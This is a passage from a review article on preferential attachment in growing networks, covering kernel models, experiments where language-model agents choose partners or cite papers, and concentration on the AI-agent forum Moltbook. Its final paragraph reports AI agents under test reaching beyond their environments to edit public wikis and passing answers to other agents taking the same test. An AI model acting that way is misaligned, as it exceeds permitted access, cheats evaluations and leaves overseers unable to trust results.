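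- **Quality instead of popularity.** Haslegrave, Jordan and Yarrow (2020), in *Condensation in preferential attachment models with location-based choice*, gave each node a fixed random quality. Newcomers draw $d$ candidates with the kernel $k+w$ and take the one with the highest quality. Condensation occurs exactly when $w$ is below $d-2$, so with the plain linear kernel it again takes three candidates.

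When newcomers choose by quality, each leader eventually loses its place to a better node that arrives later, even when condensation occurs. If newcomers choose a middle-ranked candidate instead, a single node can keep the lead permanently.

### Rankings that everyone sees

A public ranking removes the need to find popular nodes by chance. *Scale-free network growth by ranking* makes a node's chance of getting the next link depend on its rank $R$, as

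$$\frac{R^{-a}}{\sum_j j^{-a}}.$$

For $a$ between 0 and 1, this produces a power law with exponent $\nu = 1+1/a$, even if newcomers know only some of the ranks. A researcher would measure a linear kernel, because a node's rank is proportional to $k^{-(\nu-1)}$ and its chance of gaining a link is therefore proportional to $k^{a(\nu-1)}$, which equals $k$.

When $a$ is above 1, the sum in the denominator stays finite no matter how many nodes there are, so the top position gets a fixed share of all new links. For $a = 2$, the top position gets 61% and the second gets 15%. Whether condensation occurs therefore depends on how steeply attention falls from one position to the next.

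*The egalitarian effect of search engines* found that the traffic search engines send to a page grows sublinearly with the number of links to it. Users see a separate ranking for each query, and a page with few links can come first for a specific query. This evidence concerns visits, though, and a visitor does not always link to the page.

Evidence on recommendation systems is more indirect. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, studied earnings on Patreon, where fans pay creators they mostly found on other platforms. The tail exponent was close to 2 overall, and for creators who use Instagram it fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. They compare this with a copying model in which popularity decides almost every choice. But copying with one link per newcomer cannot produce an exponent below 2, and the exponents for Instagram and YouTube (1.8) are both lower.

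One possible reason, which Strauss and colleagues discuss, is that popular creators turn a larger fraction of their viewers into paying fans. If earnings grow as the 1.375th power of attention, a tail exponent of 2.1 for attention becomes 1.8 for earnings. Strauss and colleagues had to estimate many missing earnings, especially for the largest creators. The figures show strong concentration but do not identify a kernel or prove that algorithms caused the concentration.

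### Mixing in random exposure

Suppose a fraction $p$ of newcomers ignore popularity and link to a random node, while the rest follow the linear rule. A node's chance is

$$(1-p)\frac{k}{2t}+\frac{p}{t}=\frac{1-p}{2t}\left(k+\frac{2p}{1-p}\right).$$

The kernel is still linear, but ν rises from 3 to 3.2 for $p = 10\%$ and to 5 for $p = 50\%$. If the other newcomers follow a superlinear rule, one node still wins, but its share is $1-p$ instead of nearly everything.

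Random exposure has a stronger effect on a fixed set of holders. With two holders and γ = 1, any positive $p$ eventually brings the shares to 50% each. Above γ = 1, a small departure from an equal split grows by a factor of γ in the popularity-based draws and has no effect on the random ones. The equal split is therefore stable if

$$(1-p)\,\gamma \le 1.$$

At γ = 1.2, one draw in six must be random to prevent a lasting winner. At γ = 2, half of all draws must be random, and if only 10% are, the leader ends up with about 95% of the total.

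### Ageing

Old papers lose readers and old products go out of date. Sun, Medo and Staab (2020), in *Time-invariant degree growth in preferential attachment network models*, gave each node a fixed quality η and an appeal $R(\tau)$ that declines with its age τ. With linear preference, the degree grows as

$$\frac{dk}{d\tau} = c\,k\,\eta\,R(\tau), \qquad k(\tau) = \exp\left(c\,\eta\int_0^\tau R(s)\,ds\right),$$

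where $c$ is a constant.

Without ageing, the best node can grow exponentially, as fast as the network itself, and keep a fixed share of the links. If $R$ decays to zero, so does the node's percentage growth per year. A network that grows by a steady percentage eventually outgrows the node, so no node can keep a fixed share. With $R = 1/(\tau+1)$, for instance, a node's degree grows only as a power of its age. Sun and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where ageing prevented condensation for a distribution of qualities that otherwise produces it.

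Physics citations are consistent with this. In a record of 564,517 papers, average citations rose with age along almost the same curve for papers published in different years between 1965 and 1995. The curve was close to a power of age, whereas the model without ageing predicts exponential growth.

The proof requires a linear kernel and exponential growth in the number of nodes. If γ is above one, the equation becomes $dk/d\tau = c\,k^{\gamma}R(\tau)$, and its solution still becomes infinite at a finite age when $R = 1/(\tau+1)$, so appeal has to decay faster than this to keep growth steady. Ageing also has an effect only if newcomers keep arriving, because when all holders are the same age, $R$ multiplies every weight by the same factor and cancels out.

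### Limits on links

Trade-offs in choosing where to link can both create preferential attachment and limit it. In *Competition-Induced Preferential Attachment*, by Berger, Borgs and colleagues, each newcomer lands at a random point on a line and links to a node on its left. It chooses the target that minimizes a constant α times the number of nodes it must pass to get there, plus the target's number of steps from the first node.

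Each child that a node gains adds another gap on the line where a newcomer would choose the same parent. This works only up to a limit $A$, which is $1/\alpha$ rounded up to a whole number. Beyond the limit, some of the children begin to attract newcomers themselves. Among nodes that can attract links at all, the kernel is

$$\min(k, A).$$

Berger and colleagues proved that the degree distribution follows a power law with ν = 2 up to degree $A$ and falls exponentially above it. If α = 0.01, a node's chance of gaining a new link stops rising at degree 100, though its degree can still increase.

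### Missing the target

A newcomer may also aim at one node and end up at another. A student who wants to work with a famous professor may spend most of the time with a senior member of the group instead. Zhao, Maga and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum preferential attachment*, modelled this with quantum communication networks in mind, where an indirect connection can serve as well as a direct one. Each newcomer picks a target with probability proportional to $k^\gamma$. It then links to the target or one of the target's neighbours, all with equal probability. The weight of node $i$ is

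$$\frac{k_i^{\gamma}}{k_i+1}+\sum_{j\sim i}\frac{k_j^{\gamma}}{k_j+1},$$

where the sum covers its neighbours. A target with 1,000 links keeps only one newcomer in 1,001 and sends the rest to its neighbours.

For γ up to 1, simulations with 100,000 nodes gave a stretched exponential with nearly the same shape for every γ. Even linear preference no longer produces a power law. For γ above 1, Zhao and colleagues expect the largest degree to grow as

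$$N^{\gamma/(2\gamma-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes. A second layer of hubs grows as $N^{(\gamma-1)/(2\gamma-1)}$. At γ = 2, leaving out constants, this gives a leader with 10,000 links in a network of a million nodes, and followers with about 100 each. The leader's share shrinks, whereas precise targeting would give it nearly every link. The formula comes from a related model in which the newcomer always ends up at a neighbour, and its extension to this model is still a conjecture.

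The effect depends on popular targets losing almost all their newcomers. If every target instead loses the same fraction $r$ of its newcomers, a linear kernel stays exactly linear, and if everyone aims at the best-connected node, that node keeps a share of $1-r$. Imprecision can even create hubs, as when γ = 0 and newcomers always land on a neighbour of their target. This is the random friend rule, which gives some nodes a fixed share of the links.

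### Behaviour, kernel and outcome

| Behaviour | Resulting kernel | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random node's link with fixed probability $r$ | $k+1/r-2$ | Power law with ν = $1+1/r$; the top share shrinks to zero |
| Copy less often when the parent is popular | $k^\gamma$ with γ below 1 | Stretched exponential, no large hubs |
| Copy almost always when the parent is popular | Linear at high degree | Several hubs with fixed, random shares |
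| Link to a random neighbour of a random node | Depends on the neighbours' degrees | Hubs with fixed shares; nearly all other nodes have one link |
| Take the best connected of $d$ random nodes | Depends on rank by degree | Exponential fall above a degree of about $d$ |
| Take the best connected of $d$ nodes drawn by the linear rule | Depends on rank by degree | One hub with a fixed share if $d$ is 3 or more |
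| Choose from a public ranking with weight $R^{-a}$ | Linear if $a$ is below 1 | Power law if $a$ is below 1; a fixed share for the top position if $a$ is above 1 |
| Follow the linear rule, but link at random with probability $p$ | $k+2p/(1-p)$ | Thinner power-law tail; equal shares in a fixed set of holders |
| Lose interest in old nodes | $k\,\eta\,R(\tau)$ | No permanent winner if appeal decays to zero and the network grows exponentially |
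| Weigh distance against a central position | $\min(k, A)$ | Power law up to degree $A$, exponential fall above it |
| Aim by $k^\gamma$, but land anywhere in the target's neighbourhood | Depends on the neighbours' degrees | No power law; for γ above 1, a leader whose share is expected to shrink |

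## 2023 to 2026: experiments in which language models choose their partners

Since 2023, researchers have grown networks in which each agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A prompt describes the agent's situation and asks it to pick partners to link to. The researchers write the prompt, so they know exactly what the agent could see when it chose. Public records of citations or payments rarely include this information. Most of the experiments report only how unequal the resulting networks were, but one estimates the attachment exponent γ, with values from about 0.2 to 1.4.

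### Visible degrees and favourite names

In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) simulated a growing network of agents using GPT-3.5-turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. At each step, a new agent received a list of all existing agents in random order, each with a random three-character name, and had to connect to exactly $m$ of them. They varied whether the list showed each agent's number of connections, and whether agents kept their names or swapped them at random before every step.

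| | Degrees shown | Degrees hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed names | A few agents have almost all the links | Broad distribution, but older agents have no advantage |
| Names reshuffled at every step | Broad distribution, and older agents have more links | Narrow distribution, as in a random network |

When the list did not include degrees, agents could not prefer well-connected partners, but some still collected far more links than others if names stayed fixed. De Marzo and colleagues traced this to GPT-3.5's preference for certain strings of characters. An agent with a favoured name gained links faster from the moment it arrived. Similarly, each node in De Blasio and Aalen's network without feedback had a fixed rate of gaining links.

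The extreme hubs in the top left cell are not good evidence that γ was above one, although De Marzo and colleagues compared them to the result of a superlinear kernel. A favoured name works like the fixed quality in Bianconi and Barabási's model, where one node can take a fixed share of the links even under linear preference.

The version with reshuffled names and visible degrees is the cleanest test of preference for degree. De Marzo and colleagues plotted the cumulative attachment rate for networks of 300 to 2,500 agents. As the network grew, the curve came closer to a quadratic, which is the shape expected under a linear kernel. They fit the tail exponent, ν = 1.93 ± 0.12, but not γ.

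That value of ν is hard to reconcile with the plain linear rule, which gives 3. A linear kernel follows $\nu = 2 + c/m$, so it can produce a value near 2 only if the starting weight $c$ is close to zero, which gives an agent with no incoming links almost no chance of getting one. A slightly superlinear kernel could also produce what looks like a power law in a network of this size. The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 favoured well-connected agents, but not whether γ was exactly one.

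### Hiding the degrees and letting agents talk

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of LLM social simulations that first appeared in 2025, objected to this design because people rarely encounter one another as just a name and a number of friends, and because a list of degrees can reveal the purpose of the experiment. Six recent models, given the instructions from earlier network-formation studies, identified the purpose about 60% of the time.

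The redesigned experiment gave agents personalities and did not show them each other's degrees. Agents talked one to one and chose friends based on their impressions, such as how friendly the other agent seemed. The degree distribution was still broad, with ν = 2.13, compared with 1.90 in a repeat of the original design. The margin of error for the difference runs from −0.37 to 0.84, which includes zero, so the two values may not really differ.

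When *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated both versions with reworded prompts, the exponent ν was 2.23 for the redesign and 2.14 for the original. Rewording alone therefore changed the original's exponent about as much as the redesign had. None of the four tests rejected a power law, but with only about 300 agents, such a test is unlikely to reject one even if the data don't follow it.

The paper also repeated four other well-known simulations, on subjects such as fake news and herd behaviour, and the reported effects shrank or changed once similar flaws were removed. Degrees remained unequal after the flaws were removed, but this is not evidence of preferential attachment here, because the agents had no information about who was popular. Some personalities may have been more appealing than others, which would have the same effect as a favoured name. The paper does not estimate γ.

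### An exponent for friends, phone contacts and colleagues

Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, began with networks of 200 agents. Each newcomer saw who was linked to whom and could work out the degrees, which the prompt did not state. All the models linked to high-degree agents more often than chance would predict. This preference was weakest in GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 often linked to the best-connected agent, producing star-like networks.

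They fitted a tail exponent, ν, to these networks and read a higher value as a sign of stronger preference, but under the usual convention a higher ν means fewer large hubs. In a star of 200 nodes, almost every node has only one link, which pushes the fitted ν up even though one node is linked to all the others. The tail exponent is therefore a poor guide to the strength of preference in networks like these.

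Their second experiment used real networks and does yield an estimate of γ. They removed one of a person's contacts, then asked the model to choose a new contact for that person from a list that included the removed one. The list gave each candidate's attributes and position in the network. Papachristou and Yuan then fitted a choice model in which candidate $j$'s chance is proportional to

$$d_j^{\,\gamma}\; w_j^{\,a}\; c_j^{\,b},$$

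where $d_j$ is the candidate's degree, $w_j$ measures similarity to the chooser and $c_j$ is the number of contacts they have in common. The exponent on degree is γ for candidates who are alike in the other two respects. An earlier version of the study, Papachristou and Yuan (2024), gives these estimates:

| Network | Candidates per choice | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
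|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friends, Caltech | 15 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Facebook friends, Swarthmore | 15 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Facebook friends, Chicago | 15 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Phone calls in Andorra | 5 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Calls and texts in a company | 5 | 1.06 | 1.38 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.04 |

For friendships, the preference was clearly sublinear. At γ = 0.3, a candidate with twice the links is only about 1.2 times as likely to be chosen. Similarity mattered more than degree in every friendship network. In the company, three of the five models had a γ of one or more. The models also preferred managers to subordinates there, and their explanations mentioned career advancement.

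GPT-4o Mini has identical results for Swarthmore and Chicago, down to the last digit of the goodness of fit, so one entry is probably a copying error. Papachristou and Yuan rescaled each variable by its range before taking logarithms. Dividing by the range alone would leave γ unchanged, but if they also subtracted the smallest value, as is common, the coefficient is only approximately γ.

An estimate based on degree alone would probably give a higher exponent, because well-connected people tend to share more contacts with any given person. If the number of shared contacts rises in proportion to degree, this higher exponent is the sum of the exponents for degree and shared contacts. For Caltech, the sum is about 0.1 for GPT-3.5, 0.8 for GPT-4o Mini, 1.0 for GPT-4 and Claude, and 1.1 for Llama. Models whose choices depend sublinearly on degree with shared contacts held fixed could therefore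 still produce a roughly linear kernel.

The exponent may also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. An LLM gives each possible answer a score and picks it with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. If the score for a candidate with $k$ links rises as $\gamma\ln k$, the candidate's chance is proportional to

$$k^{\gamma/T}.$$

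Halving the temperature would then double the exponent. The table is for a temperature of 0.5, so by this rule the company exponent of 1.38 would fall to 0.69 at a temperature of 1. In the 200-agent networks, GPT-3.5 did choose high-degree agents more often at lower temperatures. The same model might therefore shift from sublinear to superlinear attachment when a product runs it at a lower temperature.

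The published version adds a comparison with people. About 100 people chose a friend and another 103 chose a work contact, each from three candidates. Five models answered the same questions. People and models ranked similarity, degree and shared contacts in the same order of importance. Answers from a single model varied much less than answers from different people.

### Choosing the largest from a random sample

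In the company network, the model chose from five people drawn at random. D'Souza, Krapivsky and Moore's result for such shortlists rules out very large hubs, so no employee would end up with nearly all the links, even with a γ of 1.38.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested how Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout choose partners. Each network started with four linked agents and grew to 1,500. Each new agent saw a random sample of 10 or 50 existing agents with their degrees and chose two or five of them. They compared the results with linear attachment, applied either to the whole network or only within the sample, and with a rule that always picks the sampled agents with the highest degrees. They averaged the results for each setting over 30 networks.

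The models produced networks much more like those of the always-largest rule than those of linear attachment, especially with samples of 50. Gemini came closest, but the other three models behaved similarly.

The sample size limits how large a hub can get. Suppose newcomers choose a particular agent every time they see it. In a network of $t$ agents, the agent appears in a sample of $s$ with probability $s/t$, so by the time the network has $n$ agents, it has about

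$$s\left(1+\ln\frac{n}{s}\right)$$

links. For 1,500 agents this is 220 links with samples of 50, but only 60 with samples of 10. Under linear attachment with two links per newcomer, the four founding agents would average about 67. With samples of 10, even the strongest possible preference produces no larger hubs than the linear rule, which is why the larger samples are more informative.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the degree distributions on charts and did not fit the exponent γ. Always choosing the candidate with the most links corresponds to an infinite γ, but a moderate γ can produce a similar-looking distribution. At γ = 3, a candidate with 100 links is eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 50.

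The prompt may also have exaggerated the preference. It listed only each agent's name and number of connections, so a model had little else to base its choice on. When the researchers added a trait such as age, religion or political orientation, the models no longer simply picked the most connected agents and often chose similar ones instead. This agrees with Papachristou and Yuan's result for friendships, where similarity mattered more than degree.

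### A hundred agents that ask each other for attention

In the experiments so far, agents gave up nothing to form a link, and links had no purpose. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, published in July 2026, Zhang and Krishnamurthy gave the agents a task and let them decide how much to communicate. In an earlier paper, *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025), the same group had deliberately built in preferential attachment by rewiring a network according to the agents' ratings of their neighbours, so that truthful agents would gain influence. The 2026 paper instead presents preferential attachment as emerging when agents choose freely.

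The testbed has 100 agents of two types, R and B, which differ in their underlying model or in the role that their prompt assigns. In one task, each agent has a fragment of the evidence needed to answer a question. In the other, agents debate a question and then revise their answers. The network starts with two agents of each type and no links, and grows over 100 steps as follows:

1. A central program decides whether a new agent will approach existing ones, existing agents will approach a new one, or existing agents will approach each other. It then draws the candidates.
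2. The agent that makes the approach writes a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it.
3. The other agent accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it grants an amount of text, a number of extra rounds of conversation and a level of reasoning effort.
4. The program rescales these amounts so that every step adds the same total, and adds them to the existing links.

A link's weight is therefore a running total of the communication one agent has granted another. Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured a type's influence by dividing the weight its agents had received from others by the weight those agents had granted.

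When the types differed only in their model, the type with the stronger model usually became more influential. This happened with GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B against Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemini 3.5 Flash against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. However, the agents could judge quality from more than the arguments, because their prompt included the name of the other agent's model and an instruction to favour whichever agent they judged more reliable.

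An agent's role could affect its influence more than the strength of its model did. When every agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, "explainers" gained more influence than "verifiers", and "proponents" more than "opponents". Zhang and Krishnamurthy then gave agents in the favoured roles a weaker Gemini model and the others a stronger one, and those in the favoured roles still gained more influence. The researchers call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the barriers that keep qualified people out of senior positions.

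To see how this affected the answers, they froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five more rounds, on 50 questions. The share of correct answers rose when the more reliable agents were central and fell when the less reliable ones were. They then subtracted a fixed amount from every link that ran from the favoured type to the other. Answers improved modestly where the favoured agents were the weaker ones and got worse where they were the stronger ones. This shows that who has influence matters, but the change acts only on one type's links, so it doesn't test different values of γ.

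### How much of the preference is built in

Part of the rich-get-richer pattern comes from step 1. The program does not offer both types equally often. It picks type R as the target of an approach with probability

$$\pi_R = \frac{D_R + \delta N_R}{D + \delta N},$$

where $D_R$ is the total weight on links into type R, $N_R$ is the number of R agents, and $D$ and $N$ are the totals for both types. A similar formula with outgoing weight decides which type makes the approach. This is a linear kernel plus a constant, applied to types. Zhang and Krishnamurthy justify it by the limited visibility in real networks, and they acknowledge that the final hierarchy reflects both the exposure rule and the agents' decisions.

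The agents themselves appear to contribute a fixed preference for one type. The acceptance prompt gives the other agent's role, model, evidence and pitch, but not how much communication it has already attracted, so an agent cannot directly favour a popular partner. All the feedback can come from the program, which shows a type more often once that type has accumulated more weight.

Within a type, the program picks each agent with equal probability, regardless of how many connections it has. If pitches within a type are equally persuasive, an old agent's weight grows only logarithmically, as a node's degree does when γ = 0. The paper's networks have a heavier tail than the random graph used for comparison, but any growing network has a broader distribution than a random graph with a fixed number of nodes. Exposing both types equally often would better test what the agents contribute.

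### A theorem that assumes one stable outcome

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also prove that each type's share of the communication converges to a fixed value with probability one. The proof treats the shares Θ as a system that moves, on average, towards $F(\Theta)$, the expected division of the next unit of weight. It assumes that each step adds a limited amount, that $F$ depends only on the current shares, and that the equation

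$$\dot\Theta = F(\Theta) - \Theta$$

has a single equilibrium that attracts every starting point.

The last assumption rules out the kind of lock-in that a superlinear kernel produces, where early luck decides which holder wins. The theorem does not show that LLM agents avoid such lock-in, because it covers only systems with one stable outcome.

The constant in the exposure rule helps to meet the assumption. Suppose each step adds one agent and three units of weight, half of newcomers are type R and half type B, and existing agents of both types approach each newcomer. With a constant of 1, a type with a share θ of the outgoing weight makes a fraction $(3\theta+0.5)/4$ of the approaches. If newcomers have no preference, the shares return to 50% each. If they give R agents twice as much weight as B agents, R's share settles at about 88% from any starting point, whereas with a constant of zero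 it would tend to 100%.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy show that there is a single equilibrium when the constants are large enough. In this example, if average weights can be as high as 1, their condition requires both constants to exceed 3, which means that at least half of the exposure does not depend on past communication. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the example also has a single equilibrium for some smaller constants.

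Even a share of 88% would not be condensation in the usual sense, because it belongs to a type of agent whose membership keeps growing. The theorem does not imply that any single agent keeps a fixed share. It predicts the types' shares fairly well, with a relative squared error over 100 steps of 10% for the GPT-4.1 pair and 13% for the Gemini pair.

### Do models favour famous papers?

None of these experiments asked models to choose between products or software tools with different numbers of users. Choosing which papers to cite is closer to that kind of choice, and several studies have compared the papers that models cite with those that people cite.

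*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and kept only those to papers that exist. The median citation count of these papers ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano, while the medians for the fields as a whole were between 50 and 100. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), models picked papers to cite in places where human authors had made their own choices. Their picks had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human choices for the same type of reference, and the gap was widest when the reference supported a claim.

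Neither paper estimates γ, and these ratios alone do not determine it. Suppose that citation counts in a field follow a log-normal distribution, and that the logarithm of the count has standard deviation σ. If a model picks papers with probability proportional to $k^\gamma$, the median count of the papers it picks is higher than the field's median by a factor of

$$e^{\gamma\sigma^2}.$$

For GPT-5 nano, with a field median of 100, the factor is about 11. This gives γ ≈ 2.4 if σ is 1 and γ ≈ 1.1 if σ is 1.5. For Kimi K2.5, the same two values of σ give 1.3 and 0.6. The field's median is also easy to exceed, since people who cite by the linear rule would exceed it too.

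The comparison with human authors avoids that last problem. By the same formula, a ratio of 4.5 means the model's exponent exceeds the human authors' by 1.5 if σ is 1, or by 0.7 if σ is 1.5. If people cite roughly linearly, some models would be clearly superlinear. But this assumes that models and people choose from the same pool of papers. A model that writes from memory can cite only what it remembers, and famous papers appear more often in its training data. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* may also overstate the models' preference for famous papers by leaving out fabricated references, because a model is probably more likely to get a famous paper's details right.

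Models can also favour the same papers without being shown which ones are popular. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic random lists of 30 papers, drawn from a set of 120, and let them cite at most ten. The lists had real titles and abstracts, but false author names, shuffled years and no citation counts. The twelve most-cited papers received 23% to 30% of all citations, compared with 15.6% expected from random choice. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 papers received no citations, although each appeared in about 30 lists.

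Eight human experts who worked through 53 of the same lists showed no such concentration. The twelve papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% expected by chance in a sample of that size. One expert completed most of the lists, so this is limited evidence about experts in general.

A paper's popularity in one half of a model's choices closely predicted its popularity in the other half. In a log of these choices, highly cited papers would therefore gain citations faster than the rest, as in preferential attachment, even though no model could see the earlier citations. The measured kernel would be close to linear if papers differed enough in appeal, by Golosovsky's calculation.

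Models from different companies also favoured many of the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues looked for the mixture of models that would spread citations most evenly, but even the best mixture left 55% of the excess concentration. The limit on citations had a larger effect. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and citations were no more concentrated than expected by chance.

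## 2026: concentration on platforms and payment systems used by AI agents

In the laboratory experiments, researchers decided what each agent saw before it chose a partner. Since early 2026, large numbers of agents have posted, voted and made payments on public platforms, where they follow instructions from many people and the platform's software decides what they see. The outcomes are often very unequal, but the causes are much harder to identify than in the experiments. Some of the most extreme figures come largely from payments that operators made to themselves or from accounts that one person registered in bulk.

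### Moltbook's first twelve days

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in topic communities, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers and configure.

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected 20,040 posts from the first twelve days. Attention was far more concentrated than activity. The Gini coefficient was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received, and the top 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes. Without that 1%, the Gini for upvotes was still 0.786.

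Early accounts received far more upvotes than late ones. Price and colleagues sorted accounts by the date of their first post and split them into four equal groups. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per account and the latest 1.9, a ratio of 884, though the ratio of the medians is only 21.

They describe this as consistent with preferential attachment but give several other explanations. The latest accounts had less time to collect votes. Early accounts may have had more skilled owners, received promotion during the launch or faced less competition. Agents with better content may also have joined sooner.

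Having less time to gain links can by itself leave late arrivals far behind. In a network where each newcomer places one link without regard to degree, the earliest quarter of nodes averages about 17 times as many incoming links as the latest quarter. Under the linear rule, the ratio is about 40. The measured ratio of 884 is much higher than both, but a few accounts dominate that average, and the vote counts are in some doubt.

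*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covered the same twelve days and the following month. The most popular of its 1.3 million posts has 7,858 upvotes, whereas Price and colleagues recorded one with 886,840. The top 1% of accounts have 43.5% of upvotes in the later record, less than half the earlier figure. This is a guess, but Moltbook may have removed fake votes between the two crawls.

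Moltbook also gives accounts "karma", a reputation score meant to reflect votes. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points and only four posts. Even if all four had matched the most popular post in the later record, they would have earned only about 31,000 upvotes in total. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the leading accounts did not earn their karma by taking part.

Moltbook's instructions to agents explain some of the concentration among communities. Every half hour, an agent downloads a checklist from the platform and works through it. All the posting examples in the instruction files used a community called "general", which received 63.4% of all posts. In a log of posts, this would look like a preference for the largest community, even if agents were only copying the example. The checklist did not include upvoting until about 1 March, when Moltbook rewrote it and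 told agents not to post just because time had passed. Posts per day then fell by 48%.

### Comments are less concentrated, and the leaders change

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) studies comments instead of votes. Its network from 2 February has 17,417 agents and 161,320 links, each from a commenter to the agent it replied to. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of the incoming interactions.

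Hou and Ji call this inequality extreme, but linear preference would produce about as much. Moltbook's comment network has about nine links per agent, and in a Barabási–Albert network with nine links per newcomer, the top tenth receives about 55% of incoming links. The similarity doesn't show that Moltbook follows the linear rule, but there is no sign of a stronger preference in its comment network.

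Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for accounts that stayed dominant and found none. They built a network of comments for each day and ranked accounts by PageRank, a score that is high for accounts that receive comments from other high-scoring accounts. The top accounts' combined share fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low, and different accounts led on different days.

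Growth alone could explain much of the falling share. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the number of daily active agents rose from about 200 to more than 15,000 by early February. Under the linear rule, the largest hub's share falls by a factor of about nine when a network grows that much.

The changing leaders do not show that γ is below 1/2 either. The theorem on permanent leaders applies to all the links a node has ever received, whereas a daily network contains only one day's comments. The theorem also does not specify how soon the permanent leader emerges, and Li and colleagues had only a few weeks of data.

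### Eight months of posts, and a tail exponent below 2

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) uses a much longer record, which runs to 6 October and contains 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded, which were under 1% of posts but had about half of the stored comments.

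| What they counted | Tail exponent ν | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post | 2.22 | Posts with at least 100 comments; a log-normal fits better |
| Posts per community | 1.54 | Without the five default communities |
| Subscribers per community | 2.40 | Without the five default communities |

During the launch alone, comments per post did fit a power law, with ν close to 2.0.

A linear rule with steady growth can produce an exponent ν of 2.22 or 2.40, but not 1.54. In Simon's model, with posts as the words and communities as the distinct words, ν stays above 2 as long as a fixed fraction of posts start new communities, because the average community size then stays finite. The record has 33,324 communities, one for every 126 posts, and Simon's formula gives ν = 2.01 for that ratio.

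The choice of fitting range can lower the estimate, but probably not by enough. Simon's distribution is less steep among small communities than in its tail, so fitting a pure power law to all of it, from communities with a single post upwards, would give an estimate of about 1.8.

Attachment could still be linear if the number of new communities per post fell over time. By Simon's formula for that case, a value of 1.54 would mean that doubling the number of posts increases the number of communities by only about 45%. Yule's leaf beetles, with ν ≈ 1.52, are a similar case. The dates in the public crawl would show whether the number of communities on Moltbook grew this way.

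Automated posting could also thicken the tail, because an agent can make its own community large by filling it with thousands of posts, without attracting anyone else.

### Why 0.79 is not an attachment exponent

De Marzo and colleagues also found that a post's average number of upvotes grows as the 0.79th power of its number of comments, so a post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes on average. On Reddit, the two rise roughly in proportion. The exponent stayed between 0.755 and 0.873 in every part of the data they tested. Downvotes cannot explain the slower growth in upvotes, since they made up only 0.31% of votes.

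The exponent of 0.79 resembles sublinear attachment, but it relates a post's total upvotes to its total comments, whereas an attachment kernel relates a post's existing upvotes to its chance of getting the next one. Different kernels could produce the same exponent. For example, comments and upvotes could both follow a linear rule (γ = 1), with a post's comments growing as the system's size to the power 0.90 and its upvotes as the size to the power 0.71. Upvotes would then grow as comments to the power 0.79. The same relation could also appear without any feedback, if more appealing posts attracted more of both.

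The study also measures γ(t), the average percentage growth in a post's comments over half an hour, which is easy to confuse with the attachment exponent because of its symbol. This growth rate falls roughly as one over the post's age, with a fitted power of −1.23, so a ten-hour-old post grows about 17 times more slowly, in percentage terms, than a one-hour-old post. This ageing can prevent any one post from keeping a fixed share of the comments.

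The average over posts of all sizes does not reveal the attachment exponent, but a comparison between sizes could. Among posts of the same age, percentage growth should be proportional to

$$k^{\gamma-1},$$

where $k$ is the number of comments so far. If γ is 1, posts with 10 and 100 comments grow by the same percentage. If γ is 1.2, the larger post grows about 1.6 times as fast, and if γ is 0.8, about 0.6 times as fast.

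The crawl is public and includes the time of each comment, so anyone could make this comparison. The main weakness would be at high degree, because the comment record is certain to be complete only for posts with fewer than 100 comments. Larger posts are 0.5% of the total but have about 62% of the comments.

### A wiki where recent edits mattered more than popularity

The closest thing to a measured kernel comes from an accident in May and June 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their test environments. They used the pages to pass questions and answers to other agents taking the same test. The server logs contain every edit, and the wikis were simple enough that researchers can reconstruct what was visible at each moment.

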